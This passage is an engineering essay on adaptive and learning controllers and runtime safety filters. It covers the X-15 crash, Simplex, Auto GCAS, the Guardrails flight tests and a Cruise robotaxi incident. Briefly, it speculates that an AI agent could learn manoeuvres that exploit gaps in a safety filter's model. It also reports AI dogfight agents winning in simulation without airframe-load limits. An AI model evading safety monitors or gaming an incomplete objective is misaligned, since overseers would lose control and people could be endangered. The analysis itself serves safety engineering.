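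The original accident board suspected vertigo, among other things. It recommended screening future X-15 pilots for vertigo and putting a heading indicator in the control room, according to Popular Science's *In a Fight Between a Pilot and his Aircraft*. Barshi and colleagues found no evidence that disorientation had affected Adams during the climb or the experiments.

### Two accounts of the cause

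In 2008 Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, blamed the crash on an adaptive controller that had no proof of stability. They simulated the plane and the MH-96, and represented the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in the right-hand tail surface. The simulated plane drifted off its heading, left its planned path near the top of the flight and fell into a spin. They then replaced the MH-96 with a modern adaptive controller whose update rule comes with a stability proof. After the same fault, the simulated plane completed its flight almost normally.

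The simulation shows that a controller with a proof can handle a fault that the MH-96 cannot. It is weaker evidence about what happened to Adams. The real electrical disturbance stopped eight seconds before he reported the spin, whereas the simulated loss was permanent. The simulated plane never came out of its spin, while the real one did and broke up afterwards. The paper concludes that all of the roughly 200 X-15 flights would have been safe with a modern controller, but that is a broad conclusion to draw from one simulated failure.

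NASA commissioned a new review of the accident, Dennehy, Orr and colleagues' *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (2014). In their own account, Barshi and colleagues, three of the review's four authors, trace the start of the accident to the arcing motor and attribute the plane's destruction to loads from the tail's rapid oscillation, which the MH-96 induced. NASA's 1971 report had already described two things that encourage such oscillations: delay from the filters that keep the tail from resonating, and the limit on how fast the tail can move.

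The filters were needed because an earlier control system, with lower gains, had made the tail resonate. The MH-96 used much higher gains, so its engineers added a deep notch filter, which blocks signals near the resonant frequency. But a notch filter also delays signals at lower frequencies, and a delayed correction can sustain or amplify an oscillation.

The tail's speed limit makes the delay worse as the motion grows. To follow a smooth oscillation with an amplitude of A degrees at f cycles per second, the tail must reach a peak speed of 2πfA degrees per second. At one cycle per second, a tail limited to 26 degrees per second can follow an amplitude of up to about 4 degrees. It lags behind larger oscillations by up to a quarter of a cycle. A loop that is stable for small motions can therefore become unstable for large ones, such as those of a plane that has just come out of a spin. Long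 before the X-15 flew, engineers could predict such oscillations by hand with describing-function analysis. Jeb Orr, one of the reviewers, told NASA that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed this case.

Barshi and colleagues list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor. They add that its design let an autopilot failure interfere with the pilot's control, and that switching the autopilot off would probably have prevented the fatal oscillation. They also think the flight would very likely have been recoverable if ground control had aborted it once the malfunctions were clear. Ground staff had seen erratic data from the first minute of the trouble but assumed that Adams knew more than they did.

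If Dydek and colleagues are right, designers should use only update rules with a stability proof, but a proof helps only if it covers the part that fails. In Barshi and colleagues' account, the tail was moving at its top speed during the final oscillation. The 2008 model limits how far the tail can move but not how fast. The controller in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky, 2010) likewise allows for limits on the size of a movement. The proof may therefore not cover the oscillation that destroyed the plane. Barshi and colleagues' account also points to simpler measures, such as testing the experiment's motor, labelling the indicator's mode and agreeing in advance when to abort.

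NASA's Space Launch System, the rocket for its Artemis moon missions, draws on both readings. *Path to First Flight of Adaptive Augmenting Control* (VanZwieten, Wall and colleagues, 2023) traces the rocket's adaptive control back to the MH-96. The newer system, however, multiplies the output of a conventional autopilot by a single number, the gain. The gain rises when the rocket responds sluggishly, falls when fast oscillations appear in the commands, and otherwise drifts back to 1. An early version kept it between 0.5 and 2. The designers made it a principle that the system should not keep raising the gain until it causes a limit cycle, and that the adaptation can be turned off.

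The engineers proved stability for a modified version of the part that raises the number and returns it to 1. They knew of no way to prove it for the part that lowers the number, so they analysed that part with describing functions and checked that the rocket would stay stable if the number varied anywhere within its limits. On the rocket's first flight, in November 2022, the number stayed within 10 per cent of 1 except while the boosters were burning out, which shows that the adaptation did no harm on a normal flight. The evidence that it would help in an emergency comes from simulations and from tests on an F/A-18 jet, where it suppressed a vibration that engineers had deliberately made unstable.

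### A gain that can only rise

Control theorists were already looking for better update rules before the crash. Annaswamy and Fradkov (2021), in *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning*, trace the search back to the MIT rule of 1958, which moves a parameter in the direction that reduces the current squared error. The rule can become unstable if the delay between measuring the error and adjusting the parameter is long enough. In the 1960s researchers began to use a method named after the Russian mathematician Aleksandr Lyapunov. They looked for a quantity, similar to energy, that combines the error with the mistake in the parameter, and chose an update rule under which that quantity never increases.

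A small example shows how such a proof works and how it can mislead. Suppose that a quantity y should stay at zero but grows by itself, and that a controller pushes back in proportion to y:

y' = y + v, v = −ky

(Engineers write this plant as 1/(s − 1).) Together these give y' = (1 − k)y, so any gain k above 1 brings y back to zero. If the designer doesn't know how fast y grows by itself, a natural rule is to keep raising the gain for as long as there is an error:

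k' = γy²

where γ, a positive number, sets the speed of adaptation. Now let V = y² + (k − 2)²/γ. Its rate of change is 2(1 − k)y² + 2(k − 2)y², which simplifies to −2y². V can therefore never increase, so y and k stay bounded, and y dies away.

The proof assumes that the push takes effect at once. Suppose it actually passes through two lags of 0.1 seconds each, perhaps in a valve and a motor, which the designer left out of the model. For a fixed k, the loop is stable when every root of this equation has a negative real part:

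s³ + 19s² + 80s + 100(k − 1) = 0

By a standard test, that happens exactly when k is above 1 and 19 × 80 is greater than 100(k − 1), which means k must be between 1 and 16.2. But the update rule can only raise k, because y² is never negative.

A lasting disturbance will then push the gain out of the safe range. Under a constant disturbance of size d, y settles near d/(k − 1) and never reaches zero, so k keeps climbing. Starting from 2, k reaches 16.2 after about 1,170/(γd²) seconds. If γ and d are both 1, this takes about 20 minutes, during which y shrinks from roughly 1 to 0.07 and the controller appears to be steadily improving. Once k passes 16.2, y starts to swing at about 1.4 cycles per second. As the swings grow, the gain rises faster, and nothing in the rule can lower it. With a disturbance a tenth as large, the same failure takes about 33 hours, so the controller would pass a day-long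 test.

In 1982 Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed that the adaptive controllers of the day had this kind of weakness. In their best-known counterexample, the plant is 2/(s + 1), which is stable by itself. The model omits 229/(s² + 30s + 229), which is so fast and heavily damped that most engineers would have felt safe ignoring it. At 16.1 radians per second, however, the two together delay a signal by half a cycle, so a correction at that frequency pushes the wrong way. A steady ripple at that frequency in the command is enough to make the adaptive parameter drift until the system becomes unstable.

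### Putting a cap on the gain

One remedy is projection, which keeps an adaptive parameter inside a range chosen in advance. In the small example, capping k at 10 keeps it safely below 16.2, and y settles at d/9. This error is larger than the uncapped rule's shortly before it fails, but the capped rule does not go on to fail.

The designer still has to know something about the part missing from the model. If each lag is 0.3 seconds, the safe range of gains shrinks to between 1 and about 3.3, so a cap of 10 is too high to help. At 0.5 seconds, no fixed gain works. The MH-96 also had a maximum gain, but a maximum high enough for thin air was far above the critical gain at lower altitudes. A fixed cap has to suit the worst conditions the system will meet, which reduces performance in all other conditions.

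Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013), in *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, prove when projection is enough to keep the error bounded. Their plant has a single state and an unknown growth rate, and the designer knows only a limit on the size of that rate. The dynamics missing from the designer's model must be linear and stable. The main further condition is that the whole loop must be stable for every growth rate within the limit when the gain is frozen at its cap, and must remain stable in a thin layer just below the cap. The error then stays bounded for any bounded command and any starting gain within the permitted range.

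In the proof, a large error quickly drives the gain into the thin layer. There the system behaves almost like one with a fixed, stable gain, so the error comes back down. The gain may then leave the layer and the cycle may repeat, possibly forever, but the error can't grow without limit.

The Rohrs counterexample meets the conditions. Hussain and colleagues' simulation stayed bounded with a cap of 16.7, just under the limit of about 17, and became unstable when they removed the cap. The parameter took almost 23 minutes to drift to the edge of its range, which again shows how long this kind of fault can go unnoticed.

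A bounded error can still be unsafe. Under a constant command, the same capped controller oscillated indefinitely in a limit cycle, which the theorem allows. The theorem's ceiling on the error is also extremely loose. In the Rohrs example, the thin layer is less than a ten-millionth wide, and with γ equal to 1 the paper's formulas give a ceiling in the billions, yet the error in one of the simulations never reached 1. An aircraft needs a bound smaller than the loads that would break it. The theorem also doesn't account for outside disturbances or limits on how fast an actuator can move, and Adams's plane encountered both.

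### Guarantees for controllers that learn

Many newer controllers learn a whole model of a system, or a complete way of acting, where the MH-96 adjusted a few gains. Schoellig, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Learning-Based Control*, review this work and set out what each method takes for granted and what it can guarantee. Some of their main cases are these:

| What the controller learns | What its designers must supply | What they can guarantee |
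|---|---|---|
| The coefficients of a model | The form of the equations and a bound on the errors in the coefficients | Stability, and limits that hold for every model within the bound |
| A model with error bars, from a Gaussian process | Assumptions about the noise and how smoothly the system behaves | Limits that hold with a stated probability |
| A feedback gain, directly from recordings | A linear system that doesn't change, varied enough data and a bound on the noise | Stability despite the noise |
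| A fast imitation of a slower, trusted controller | The trusted controller and a margin for copying errors | Limits that hold despite those errors |
| A way of acting, by trial and error without a model | A reward and a list of possible actions | Nothing from the method itself |

The last row is model-free reinforcement learning, which has produced some of the most impressive results on complicated machines. Designers who want a guarantee have to add it separately, for example with a safety filter based on a control barrier function, which blocks commands that would take the system out of a safe region. Building the filter requires some knowledge of how the system moves, which model-free learning was supposed to make unnecessary.

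A false assumption can do more harm than an acknowledged gap. Schoellig and colleagues warn that one statistical method in their survey, Bayesian linear regression, becomes overconfident if the designer picks the wrong form for the equations. Its error bars stay narrow even though its predictions are wrong. The designer of the small example made much the same mistake by leaving out the two lags. The proof was valid, but nothing in it showed that the lags were missing.

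Most of the methods in the review learn offline: engineers collect data and train the controller before putting it to use. A controller that stays fixed in operation can't drift as the gain k did. But if its operators keep retraining it on data its own behaviour helped produce, they recreate the feedback loop, with a longer delay.

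## Flight tests of a safety filter on an F-16

Engineers who can't prove that a learning controller is safe can pair it with a simpler one they trust. In the Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, an advanced controller runs the machine most of the time, while a decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to a baseline controller when the machine comes too close to breaking a safety condition. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) describes a version in which engineers certify the decision module and the baseline controller in advance and leave the advanced controller uncertified. *S3A* (2012) mentions early uses of Simplex in pacemakers, avionics and a fleet of remote-controlled cars.

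As with the gate on the trolley's motor, the safety argument makes no assumptions about the advanced controller. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, point out that verifying the safety components gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that engineers needn't repeat the work when the main controller changes. A controller that retunes itself all day is, from this point of view, just one that changes often. (They add that such a filter doesn't remove the need for some confidence in the main controller.)

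The decision module has to act while the trolley can still stop before the wall. The positions and speeds from which this is possible form an invariant set under full braking, meaning that a trolley that starts in the set with its brakes fully on never leaves it. If the decision module blocks every command that would take the trolley out of the set, the brakes always go on in time.

For complicated machines, the set is often too hard to calculate in advance. The onboard computer can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current state repeatedly as the machine runs. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, proved that with such checks even the backup controller does not need to be verified. If it proposes a plan that fails the check, the machine follows the last plan that passed. In one of their case studies,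 neural networks kept groups of simulated F-16s from colliding, although the networks sometimes produced unsafe commands.

### Pulling up at the last moment

F-16s have carried a filter of this kind, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), since 2014. The pilot is the unverified controller, and the backup is a roll to wings level followed by a 5 g pull-up. The computer continually predicts the path this manoeuvre would take and compares it with a digital terrain map. If the path, plus a buffer, would touch the ground, the computer starts the manoeuvre.

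In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g. The plane fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds while the instructor shouted over the radio from another jet. Auto GCAS levelled the wings, pulled up and recovered the plane less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's page *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. *Auto GCAS*, from the developer, Lockheed Martin, puts the count at 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. The head of the company's Israeli branch gave the same figures as a minimum on 2 December 2026, as NEWSru.co.il reported in *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Israel is about to install the system on its F-16s, and the US Navy will fit it to Super Hornets and Growlers,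 according to Aviation Week.

According to Air Force statistics, 75 per cent of F-16 pilot deaths occur when pilots fly undamaged planes into the ground. AFRL says Auto GCAS can prevent 98 per cent of those crashes. If both figures are right, the system could prevent about 73 per cent of all F-16 pilot deaths, and improving its software could reduce the remaining risk only slightly.

Hobbs and colleagues list the system's design requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere and prevent collisions. The system must not activate during landing or aerial refuelling, at very low speed, or when a component it relies on has failed. The pilot can interrupt a manoeuvre, choose smaller buffers for low flying or switch the system off.

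This order makes sense because pilots won't use a system they find annoying. In a 1995 study, pilots dived towards the ground at various angles and pulled up when they no longer felt comfortable. Engineers used the results to set a standard under which the system should step in only when less than 1.5 seconds remain to start the manoeuvre in time. One pilot told researchers that pilots would probably turn the system off after a single false activation. An Auto GCAS that stepped in earlier might therefore have saved fewer people.

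### Room to turn round

Auto GCAS takes over the controls completely for a few seconds. That is ideal for an unconscious pilot, but not for one who wants to fly along the edge of a permitted area for several minutes. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026) built a filter for the second kind of pilot, called Guardrails, which they describe in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*. It mixes the pilot's commands with those of a backup manoeuvre, in proportions that depend on how much room is left.

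The model describes the plane with eight numbers: its roll, pitch and heading, its position north and east, its altitude, its roll rate and its load factor. The load factor is roughly the lift divided by the plane's weight, and the pilot feels it as g. Straight and level flight takes 1 g. Guardrails acts on the plane by commanding its roll rate and load factor.

A function h measures how far the plane is from breaking a limit. For an altitude floor, h is the plane's height above the floor, and for a ceiling, its distance below the ceiling. For a geofence, a line on the map that the plane must not cross, h depends on the time left before the plane would reach the line. When several limits apply, h is the smallest of the margins. The designer has to put margins in feet, g and seconds on a common scale to compare them, and the choice of scale affects which limit takes effect first.

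A positive h shows only that the plane is within its limits now. The plane also needs room for its backup manoeuvre, a 180-degree turn at constant altitude. In a steady turn at speed V and bank angle φ, the radius is V²/(G·tan φ), where G is the acceleration of gravity, and the load factor is 1/cos φ. At 200 metres per second and 60 degrees of bank, the radius is about 2.4 kilometres, the pilot feels 2 g and the turn takes 37 seconds. Banking to 75 degrees cuts the radius to 1.1 kilometres but raises the load to 3.9 g.

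Levelling out also uses up altitude. By the paper's simplified equations, a plane at the same speed that pulls 2 g loses about 50 feet coming out of a 5-degree dive and about 1,700 feet coming out of a 30-degree dive. A pilot 1,000 feet above the floor can therefore level out in time from the shallow dive with a 2 g pull, but not from the steep one.

Guardrails finds the remaining room by simulation. From the current state x, the computer predicts the path of the backup turn over the next T seconds and works out a second margin:

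m(x) = the smaller of (the lowest value of h along the path) and (b at the end of the path)

Here b is a function that is zero or more once the turn is complete. If m is zero or more, the plane can turn round without breaking a limit. The safe set is all the states for which m is zero or more.

The safe set is invariant under the backup manoeuvre. To see why, suppose m is zero or more and the plane starts its turn. One second later, it is one second along a path the computer has already checked, so the rest of that path is within the limits. The new prediction extends one second further, but by then the plane has finished turning and is flying level, away from the fence, which it can keep doing. So m is still zero or more, and the same argument applies a second later.

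This depends on the plane having open sky ahead after the turn, as it does with a single straight fence. Inside a closed box, the plane would soon reach the opposite side, so circling would be a better backup. The paper's example of b checks only the heading, so the designer must separately ensure that the plane has stopped climbing or descending by the end of the turn.

### Blending two commands

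Guardrails sets the backup's share of control, λ, by this rule:

λ = exp(−βm), command = (1 − λ) × pilot's command + λ × backup command

When m is zero or less, λ is 1. β controls how sharply the backup comes in. For example, if β is 0.01 per foot, λ is about 0.007 at a margin of 500 feet, and the pilot would hardly notice the filter. At 50 feet, λ is about 0.61.

Suppose the pilot pushes the stick forward, commanding 0.5 g, while the backup command is 1.5 g to level the plane. With a margin of 500 feet, the combined command is 0.51 g, almost exactly what the pilot asked for. With a margin of 50 feet, it is 1.11 g, which starts to raise the nose. The two commands have equal weight at a margin of 69 feet, where the combined command is 1 g.

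At the edge of the safe set, m is zero and λ is 1, so the plane follows the backup command exactly. The backup never takes the plane out of the set, so the pilot can fly up to the edge but cannot cross it. Singletary and colleagues prove this for any pilot commands, including those from an impaired pilot, a hostile pilot or a neural network, provided that the functions involved don't jump as the plane's state changes.

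Most recent filters of this type use a control barrier function instead. This is a function h that is positive inside a safe set and zero at its edge, and for which some available command always satisfies a condition such as

h' ≥ −ah

where a is a positive constant. While the condition holds, h can shrink by only a limited fraction each second, so it never falls below zero. At every moment the filter solves a small optimisation problem to find the command nearest to the pilot's that meets the condition.

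For the trolley at distance d from the wall, with brakes that can slow it by 1 metre per second every second, h = 2d − v² works. With a = 1 per second, the condition limits the push u to at most h/(2v) − 1. Suppose a driver moving at 1 metre per second wants a full push of 1. At 5 metres from the wall, the filter leaves the push alone. At 2 metres it cuts the push to 0.5, and at 1.5 metres it cuts it to zero, so the trolley coasts. At 1 metre it brakes at half strength, and at half a metre it brakes fully. If the driver is already braking harder than the filter requires, the filter changes nothing.

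The blending rule lacks this last property because it depends only on the margin, not on whether the pilot's command is safe. With 50 feet left and the same 1.5 g backup command, a pilot pulling up at a sensible 3 g would get about 2.1 g. The plane still climbs away, and the pilot regains authority as the margin grows, but the filter has weakened a command that needed no correction.

In exchange, blending takes much less computing. Applying the barrier condition to m would require calculating how the whole predicted path shifts when any of the plane's eight numbers changes slightly. The standard method tracks an 8-by-8 table of sensitivities along the path, which adds 64 equations to the original eight. Blending needs only the value of m. It also always gives an answer, whereas an optimiser may have no command that satisfies all its conditions.

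### Pilots try to break the limits

Singletary and colleagues tested Guardrails on the X-62A VISTA, a modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to try out flight software. Between 9 and 20 September 2024, they completed 14 test points in five flights at Edwards Air Force Base in California. A human pilot flew all five flights and was told to try to break the limits. The paper also presents Guardrails as a supervisor for AI pilots, but the flight results don't include an AI pilot.

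For the altitude test, the team set a floor at 18,700 feet and a ceiling at 22,700 feet (about 5,700 and 6,900 metres), so that the plane would still be high above the ground if the filter failed. Starting just under 21,000 feet, the pilot tried to climb through the ceiling and then to descend through the floor. The plane stayed within both limits. The pilot always had some authority because λ never reached 1, and λ dropped quickly when the pilot steered away from a limit.

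The plane bounced gently up and down while the pilot pushed against the altitude floor for nearly a minute. As it sank, λ rose and the backup command lifted it, which lowered λ and let the pilot push it down again. A safety filter is a feedback loop, so it can oscillate. The team could have reduced the bouncing by giving the backup more authority near the limit, but they preferred to leave that authority with the pilot.

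In the geofence test, the pilot flew straight at the fence. Guardrails banked the plane until it was flying parallel to the fence, and for about 25 seconds the pilot tried to roll towards the forbidden side. With λ close to 1, the plane hardly responded. Guardrails didn't complete the 180-degree turn, because a plane flying parallel to a fence can turn directly away from it and so needs little room. Guardrails can therefore use an abrupt backup manoeuvre to produce steady flight along a limit.

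Later tests combined the fence with an altitude floor and a load limit. In one, the pilot reached the floor while turning hard towards the fence and pulled sharply on the stick. Guardrails let the plane pull up but held the command to 4 g. In another, the pilot repeatedly tried to break the limits for ten minutes, and the plane never crossed the fence or the floor.

The filter enforced the load limit less precisely. The permitted range was 0.2 to 4 g, and the measured load went outside it several times, by fractions of a g. Guardrails enforced this limit by capping the command. In the team's model, the load approaches a constant command smoothly and never overshoots it, but the real plane's response is more complicated. A slightly lower cap would fix the problem, and a small excess over 4 g does not harm a fighter pilot. But if the limit had been the load at which a wing breaks, the same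 error could have been fatal.

Singletary and colleagues report a 100 per cent success rate, which is true if overshoots don't count as failures. Even if the test points had been a random sample of all the ways to try to break the limits, fourteen successes would rule out only failure rates above about 19 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. Commercial aviation requires catastrophic failures to be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Test flights alone cannot demonstrate a rate that low, so most of the confidence has to come from the proof.

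### AI agents at the controls

Learned agents have also flown the X-62A, under a different safeguard. AFRL reported that they flew it on 12 test flights against simulated opponents in December 2022. An official said the plane's safety trip system sped up the work because the team could revise an agent after one flight and fly it again within hours without airworthiness problems. Being able to revise agents this quickly is the main practical advantage of the Simplex approach.

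In 2023 the AI agents fought mock dogfights against F-16s flown by human pilots. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. Safety pilots on board could disengage the AI independently but never had to during the dogfights.

That is good evidence that the agents behaved well in those fights, but much weaker evidence that a safety pilot could have prevented an accident. The planes came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. If that was their closing speed, they were little more than a second from colliding, and a pilot would have needed most of that second just to notice a mistake.

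The agents had first beaten human pilots in simulations that had no rules against overloading the airframe, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The engineers added such rules before the live flights. This was an ordinary case of incomplete specification, because a score for winning dogfights leaves out the condition of the plane afterwards, which human pilots consider without being told.

In April 2026, agents on the Air Force's X-62A used live infrared data to intercept an airborne target. In *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*, Kohler also mentions tests of "enhanced safety rules" to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users. He doesn't explain how the rules work, so it's unclear whether they resemble Guardrails.

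AI agents have also begun to fly more ordinary F-16s, under a programme called VENOM. The modified jets first flew in June 2026, and an agent first controlled one in flight in July (AFRL, *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests*, 2026). A pilot in the cockpit monitors the agent and can flip a switch to change between human and AI control (DARPA, 2026). DARPA plans to test several agents in flight and to prepare for human pilots commanding teams of uncrewed aircraft. Those aircraft will depend more on automatic protection because they will have no pilot on board to take over.

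In these flights a human guarded against the AI's mistakes, whereas the Guardrails tests used the filter to guard against a human's. The proof holds whether a human or an AI is flying, as long as the model of the plane is right. If the model is wrong, who is flying may matter a lot. A test pilot tries to break a limit a few dozen times, in the most obvious ways. An agent trained to gain some advantage near a limit could try millions of manoeuvres in simulation and more in flight, and might settle on exactly those where the plane doesn't behave as the model predicts. To test for this, someone would have to train an agent to break the limits and fly it with the filter on.

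### What the guarantee depends on

The proof for Guardrails uses a simple model that treats the plane as a point and ignores wind and changes in airspeed. Suppose a plane flying at 200 metres per second starts its turn, at a 60-degree bank, at the last possible moment, with a wind of 20 metres per second blowing towards the fence. By the paper's equations, the plane would just touch the fence, but the wind would carry it about 380 metres past.

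Singletary and colleagues defend simple models by pointing to walking robots and drones that have stayed safe with even cruder ones. This is encouraging, but an engineer still needs to quantify how far a particular plane can stray from its model. The filter can then keep a buffer at least as large as the expected error. Alternatively, it can predict all the paths the plane could take in winds up to some strength, and act if any of them reaches a limit. Both methods shrink the region in which the pilot can fly freely, and both fail if the wind is stronger than the designer expected.

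The filter can tolerate any change in the pilot or the agent, but not a change in how the plane responds to its controls. If a damaged tail doubles the time the plane takes to roll, the computer will predict the turn incorrectly and start it too late.

The designer also has to think of each limit and write it as a function, which is easy for an altitude or a line on a map. During some of the tests, the plane lost speed rapidly. Nothing in h concerned speed, so the filter could classify the plane as safe even as it became too slow for its wings to hold it up. Singletary and colleagues suggest adding limits on pitch and angle of attack, the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. This would probably help, but the team proposed it after seeing the problem in flight.

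Some of what people want from a machine has little to do with its motion. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most filters check for collisions, road boundaries and similar local dangers. A car could pass every such check and still take a turn that leaves it without enough fuel to reach its destination. With some effort, the fuel requirement can also be written as a function. The problem is much harder for filters on language-model agents, because nobody has a formula for how close an email is to being harmful.

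Finally, the backup has to work when the pilot needs it. On 6 May 2023 an F-16 took off into thick cloud in South Korea and had a partial power failure 11 seconds later. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *New Report* (2024) reports that it lost its navigation system, radio and Auto GCAS in less than 30 seconds. The horizon display was wrong but, according to the U.S. Air Force's accident report, gave no sign of failure. The pilot checked it against the standby display, which was also wrong, and could not work out which way was up.

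A single fault had removed both the pilot's ability to fly the plane and the system meant to step in when the pilot can't, just as a power surge can destroy both a heater and its cut-out. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) warns that plain redundancy is still vulnerable to such shared faults, and recommends backups that use different methods or sensors. *S3A* puts the safety controller on a separate processor, which helps if the main computer is hacked or crashes, but both processors still need power and a correct reading of the horizon.

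If Auto GCAS had kept running with a false horizon, it could have rolled the plane upside down and pulled it into the ground, which is why its designers made it shut down when its sensors fail. A car whose sensors fail could at least try to stop, though that is not always safe. The F-16's pilot came out of the cloud too low to recover and ejected 710 feet above the ground, using a backup that did not need the plane's electrical power or instruments.

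## Robotaxis and the problem of a safe stop

Unlike an aircraft, a car can stop and stay where it is. Companies that run robotaxis, which are taxis with no human driver, rely on this whenever the software can't handle a situation. But the car can run someone over while pulling in to the kerb, or block the street once it has stopped.

### Counting on the driver

Carmakers already include human control in their risk calculations. Under ISO 26262, the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in cars, engineers give every hazard three ratings. Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening or fatal injuries). Exposure runs from E0 to E4 and measures how often the car is in a situation where the hazard could hurt someone. Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

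Together the ratings give an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D, and a higher level demands stricter design and testing. QM, for "quality management", means that ordinary procedures are enough. Jama Software's *What Is an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL)?* reproduces the full grid. These are the levels for the worst injuries, S3:

| | C1 | C2 | C3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | QM | QM | A |
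| E2 | QM | A | B |
| E3 | A | B | C |
| E4 | B | C | D |

Suppose a fault makes the power-steering motor turn the wheels sharply in traffic. Somebody could die (S3), and cars are in traffic on almost every trip (E4). If the motor is too strong for most drivers to resist, the hazard is rated C3 and the steering needs level D. If engineers fit a weaker motor that most drivers can overpower, the rating drops to C2 and the level to C. The fault is just as likely with the weaker motor, but the engineers can count on the driver to deal with it.

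If no rating is zero, the grid is equivalent to adding the ratings. A total of 10 gives D, 9 gives C, 8 gives B, 7 gives A and anything lower gives QM. One step of controllability therefore counts as much as one step of severity.

Electronic Design's *Understanding ISO 26262 ASILs* points out that controllability means control by the driver, not by the car's electronics. If a hazard was rated C1 because any driver could cope with it, that rating loses its basis when a company removes the driver. Passengers can't take over the steering, and people outside can do little except get out of the way. It seems right to rate such a hazard C3, which moves an S3, E4 hazard from level B to level D. The company then has to build the driver's safety role into the car, and nobody on board can correct that part if it fails.

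### Knowing when to give up

A robotaxi's operational design domain is the set of conditions in which it is meant to drive itself, such as certain streets, speeds and kinds of weather. It is a safe operating envelope written as a list. From 2021 to 2024, for example, the domain of Waymo's driverless cars excluded freeways.

When a fault or a change in conditions prevents a car from continuing, it has to reach a minimal risk condition. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, notes that the industry's definition requires only a "stable stopped" condition that reduces the risk of a crash. Despite the name, some other action might carry less risk. The manoeuvre used to reach this condition serves the same purpose as the F-16's backup controller, but without a proof that it ends somewhere safe.

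Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, sorted its cars' faults into five degraded states by severity. In the first, the fault was harmless and the car could finish its shift. In the second, it finished its trip and went back for repair. In the third, it pulled over. In the fourth, it slowed down gradually while avoiding places such as junctions, and in the fifth, it stopped quickly in its lane. This order is sensible, but it is based on how well the car can still drive, and the safest place to stop also depends on who is nearby.

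Robotaxi companies also employ remote assistants, who can look through a car's cameras and answer its requests for help. This differs from remote driving, in which somebody steers the car from a distance. Cruise's assistants were contractors in Arizona, more than 1,000 kilometres from San Francisco, and they didn't watch each car continuously.

### Pulling over with a pedestrian underneath

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise car and a Nissan with a human driver were waiting side by side at a red light in San Francisco. After the light changed, a pedestrian stepped into the crossing on the far side of the junction, against her signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane and stopped in the Nissan's, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan's driver hit her at 35 kilometres per hour, throwing her in front of the Cruise car, and then fled.

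Cruise (2024) published an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel, with a technical analysis by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The car's sensors had tracked the pedestrian for more than half a minute. While she was crossing its lane, the car more than doubled its speed because the software predicted, correctly, that she would be out of the lane before it reached her. Koopman points out that California law tells drivers to slow down for a pedestrian in a crossing. The predicted paths of the pedestrian and the Nissan were consistent with a collision, but the planning software checked only for conflicts with the car's own path.

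She landed about 6.5 metres ahead of the car's front bumper, 0.78 seconds before the car hit her. Exponent calculated that the car would just have avoided her if it had sent a brake command at that instant. It sent the command half a second later and hit her at 30 kilometres per hour. Exponent thinks a human driver would probably have hit her too, but says an attentive driver would not have done what the car did next.

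Cruise's software chose its response to a collision based on where the car was hit. The car would make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but would pull over in the outermost lane after a side collision, which the software ranked as less severe. The software inferred the point of impact from the object's tracked position just before the collision. The pedestrian was lying so close to the car that its lidars, or laser scanners, could detect only one raised leg. The inaccurate track placed her beside the car, so the software recorded a side collision.

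The car stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact, with the pedestrian underneath, and started moving again a twentieth of a second later. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map had the edge of that lane wrong, so the software didn't classify the spot as a stopping place. The car dragged her about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres per hour. One of its side cameras showed her feet and lower legs the whole time.

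The remote assistants connected within five seconds, but the car was already pulling over. A fault monitor finally stopped it, because the pedestrian's body was resisting the car's motion and one rear wheel had turned out of step with the others, which put the car in a degraded state that required it to stop. Koopman writes that it might otherwise have dragged her up to 30 metres. Because the monitor only compared the wheels with one another and had nothing to do with pedestrians, it still worked in a situation nobody had planned for.

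Exponent found no broken hardware and no software faults that could have contributed. ISO 26262 addresses malfunctions, so careful ratings for every component would probably have missed this problem. The pullover rule didn't require that nobody be under the car, a condition a human driver would take for granted. It also relied on a guess about where the impact had been. If the software had assumed the worst case when that position was uncertain, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

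In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, the software in some cases tried to pull the car over when it should have stayed still. Koopman recommends that before moving after a collision, a car locate every vulnerable person nearby, including anyone underneath it, and wait briefly for a remote assistant. He suspects that criticism of stranded robotaxis for blocking traffic had encouraged Cruise to clear the road quickly.

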